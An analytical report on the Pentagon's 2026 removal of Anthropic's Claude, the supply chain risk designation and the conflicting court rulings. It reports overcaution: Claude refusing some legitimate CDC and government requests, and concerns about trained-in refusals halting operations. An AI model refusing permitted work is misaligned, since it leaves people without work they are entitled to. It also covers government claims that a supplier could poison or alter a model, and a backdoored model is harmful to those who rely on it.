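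Much of the military's use of Claude ran through other companies. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through its partners' platforms, and defence contractors built Claude into their own products. The Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence through one of these products, the Maven Smart System from the American data company Palantir, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre. The Pentagon therefore could not remove Claude just by cancelling its own contract with Anthropic, because Palantir and other contractors also had to change their products.

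The Pentagon also had no second model ready. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, calling it a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". He said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any single model might fall behind its competitors.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

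Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could pick a target and strike it without a person deciding to. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's new platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

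Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons alone, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

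Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to do so. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The removal order followed on 5 March, according to the California court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to 6 March, based on a later appeals opinion. The order covered all the department's systems and networks and required officials to write the ban into current and future contracts with the defence industry.

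### Whether a supplier's terms are a security risk

Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Officials had feared that Huawei could do much the same through software updates.

The evidence in the California case did not support the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude while the military was using it. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it off or see what users ask it. To alter its behaviour, the company would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. In this respect, the military's Claude was more like a downloaded model than a Huawei base station.

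The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Tests cannot rule this out, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular then depended on whether it trusted the company's intentions.

The Pentagon had a better argument about refusals. A contractual limit cannot by itself stop a mission, because Anthropic cannot technically enforce it or directly see how the military uses Claude. But a refusal trained into the model can stop a task at once, without anyone at Anthropic deciding to stop it. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on this danger in its opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noting that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once.

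In one example from the California record, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), America's public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. These refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions. The military can test a model for refusals on realistic tasks before relying on it, but it can't test every request it will make in a war.

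Two other things made the Pentagon doubt Anthropic. Michael said that the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two limits. A commander could reasonably worry about software that might require such a call during an operation. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the California court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

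People disagree about whether Claude belongs in the same category as suspected foreign equipment. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised reliability concerns but argued that the designation went beyond the law.

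With both Anthropic and Huawei, the buyer depends on a supplier whose decisions it does not control. But Anthropic stated its limits openly, so the Pentagon could plan around them or buy from somebody else. A supplier acting on secret orders would give no warning. The Pentagon had good reason to find a second supplier and perhaps to leave Anthropic altogether, but much less reason to treat the company as a likely saboteur.

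The government's behaviour also makes the sabotage claim hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying they were "very close". In April other agencies were reportedly starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude is easier to explain, because a department that depends on a product may fear losing it. The six-month phase-out doesn't show bad faith either, since governments often let equipment they distrust stay in use until a replacement is ready, as Britain has with Huawei.

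### Seven months to change models

Civilian agencies acted almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on 27 February, the day of Trump's announcement. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. Where employees used Claude through a website or a shared platform, an administrator could switch off access, as many governments had done with DeepSeek's app.

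On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government-wide ban and the first designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation, so the military continued removing Claude.

The Pentagon also kept using Claude. Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and the appeals court wrote in April of "an active military conflict". Claude was probably one of the tools in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, though that phrase alone does not establish it, because the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*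 (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Stage of removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 0 | Pentagon orders removal |
| 8 June | 95 | Tests of replacements on classified systems reported |
| 1 September | 180 | Deadline |
| 10 September | 189 | Michael says about 90 per cent has moved |
| 5 October | 214 | BBC reports that use has ended |

Michael told reporters in September that the military had moved all its Maven and Palantir work "months ago" and would finish the rest by the end of the month. He did not explain what the 90 per cent measured. If it was the share of systems, the remaining 10 per cent could have included some of the most heavily used ones.

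In early October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said that Claude was still being actively used to analyse data the previous week, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), a summary in Russian. If that analysis ran through Maven, Michael's "months ago" was wrong or left something out. Palantir may have changed Maven's main model while some tasks inside the system still used Claude. The last users may also have switched in the few days before the announcement.

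The Pentagon's use of Claude ended about five weeks after the deadline. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026), citing the BBC, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. Each replacement also had to work with the surrounding software. If the Pentagon tested the new models as it had tested each version of Claude, its cloud providers had to check the models' security and its own evaluators had to compare the models' answers on realistic tasks.

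It is harder to tell whether the change disrupted military work. Michael said it had "been great", that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that xAI's Grok was much faster than both. He had written the memo against Anthropic and was responsible for the replacement, so he had a strong reason to call it a success. He offered no measurements, but his claim is plausible because the new models were released after the version of Claude they replaced.

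An unnamed official complained to Vincent about GenAI.mil, which did not let users build AI agents or connect the models to their email. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. Claude had not been running on GenAI.mil before the dispute, so the complaint shows that the military's tools were limited, not that removing Claude made them worse.

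Contractors had clearer grounds for complaint. In a brief supporting Anthropic, trade associations described cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray". They said their members did not know what to do about products that contained work done with Claude's help. A company can replace a model that answers questions inside its software, but code that Claude helped write remains after the company closes its Claude account. The associations had reason to stress the damage because they wanted the designation overturned, but Lin found it undisputed that many contractors had begun looking for ways to stop relying on Anthropic.

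### Antivirus software, an AI model and a radio mast

The US government had ordered agencies to remove a supplier's software before. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to find products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. The department cited some company officials' links to Russian intelligence, as well as Russian laws that could compel the company to help. Antivirus software can read most files on a computer, so a hostile state could use it to learn a great deal. Kaspersky denied helping any government spy.

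Congress then banned federal use of Kaspersky products from 1 October 2018, a little over a year after the directive. The Claude order therefore had a shorter final deadline, even though the work was harder. An administrator can often uninstall an antivirus program from many computers at once and replace it with a competitor that does much the same job. Most agencies also had little to remove. A Homeland Security official told Congress in November 2017 that only about 15 per cent of the agencies that had replied had found any Kaspersky products.

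The 2017 directive also avoided some of the hardest cases, because it did not apply to national security systems or to Kaspersky code that other companies had built into their products. The Claude order covered both, and the Pentagon used Claude most in those systems. A military analyst may also have written instructions and checks to suit how a particular model behaves. Changing the model can mean rewriting all of these, whereas a new antivirus program usually runs in the background without changing the analyst's work.

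Claude was still much quicker to replace than a radio network. American carriers had certified fewer than half of their Huawei and ZTE replacement projects as complete 13 months after full funding arrived. A contractor can test a new model in one place and then release it to thousands of users, while a carrier has to send a crew to every mast. The Pentagon also had several American suppliers competing for the work, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

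The Pentagon's power as a customer also mattered. It was ordering changes to systems that it used and paid for, and contractors that refused risked losing their largest customer. The British government, by contrast, had to impose its Huawei order on private operators that were earning money from the old equipment. The Pentagon's position shortened the argument over who should do the work, though it did not make the software easier to change.

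A second model would have made the removal even easier if contractors had already connected it to their products and tested it. It would also have reduced the harm from any refusal, because an officer could have sent the same task to the second model. In the break-even inequality, a tested alternative lowers the loss, L, even if people disagree about the probability that the first supplier will cause trouble.

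### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied different laws to different measures.

| | California, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
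|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Defence procurement law enacted after a 2010 Senate report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures in dispute | Government-wide ban, ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and first designation | Exclusion from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them |
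| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |

The older law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin concluded that Congress had meant covert attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a bare statement that none were available.

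The 2018 law has a wider definition, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, in a way that disrupts its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the dispute over the overseas operation gave the Pentagon enough reason to act. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

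Lin could not rule on the exclusion under the 2018 law, because Congress reserved such cases for the Washington court. But the two courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, citing Michael's complaints about its statements to the press and Hegseth's post accusing it of "arrogance". Katsas attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal to sign. Both explanations have some support, since Anthropic refused the terms and publicly criticised them within the same few days. Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic is much harder to explain as a dispute over terms.

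Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, had sounded doubtful about Anthropic's case at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. But that was the majority's view, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

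How many suppliers the law can reach depends on whether "manipulate" requires hostile intent. If it does, the law mainly covers saboteurs; if not, it could also cover a company that builds in a safety limit the Pentagon dislikes. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

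Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but not punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the wider ban, which would have covered any commercial dealings with Anthropic. That would have gone further than the Section 889 rule on Chinese cameras, which Congress authorised and which covers only the use of the suppliers' products.

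On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth denied the company the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. A victory would let Anthropic compete for military work again but would not oblige the Pentagon to put Claude back into Maven.
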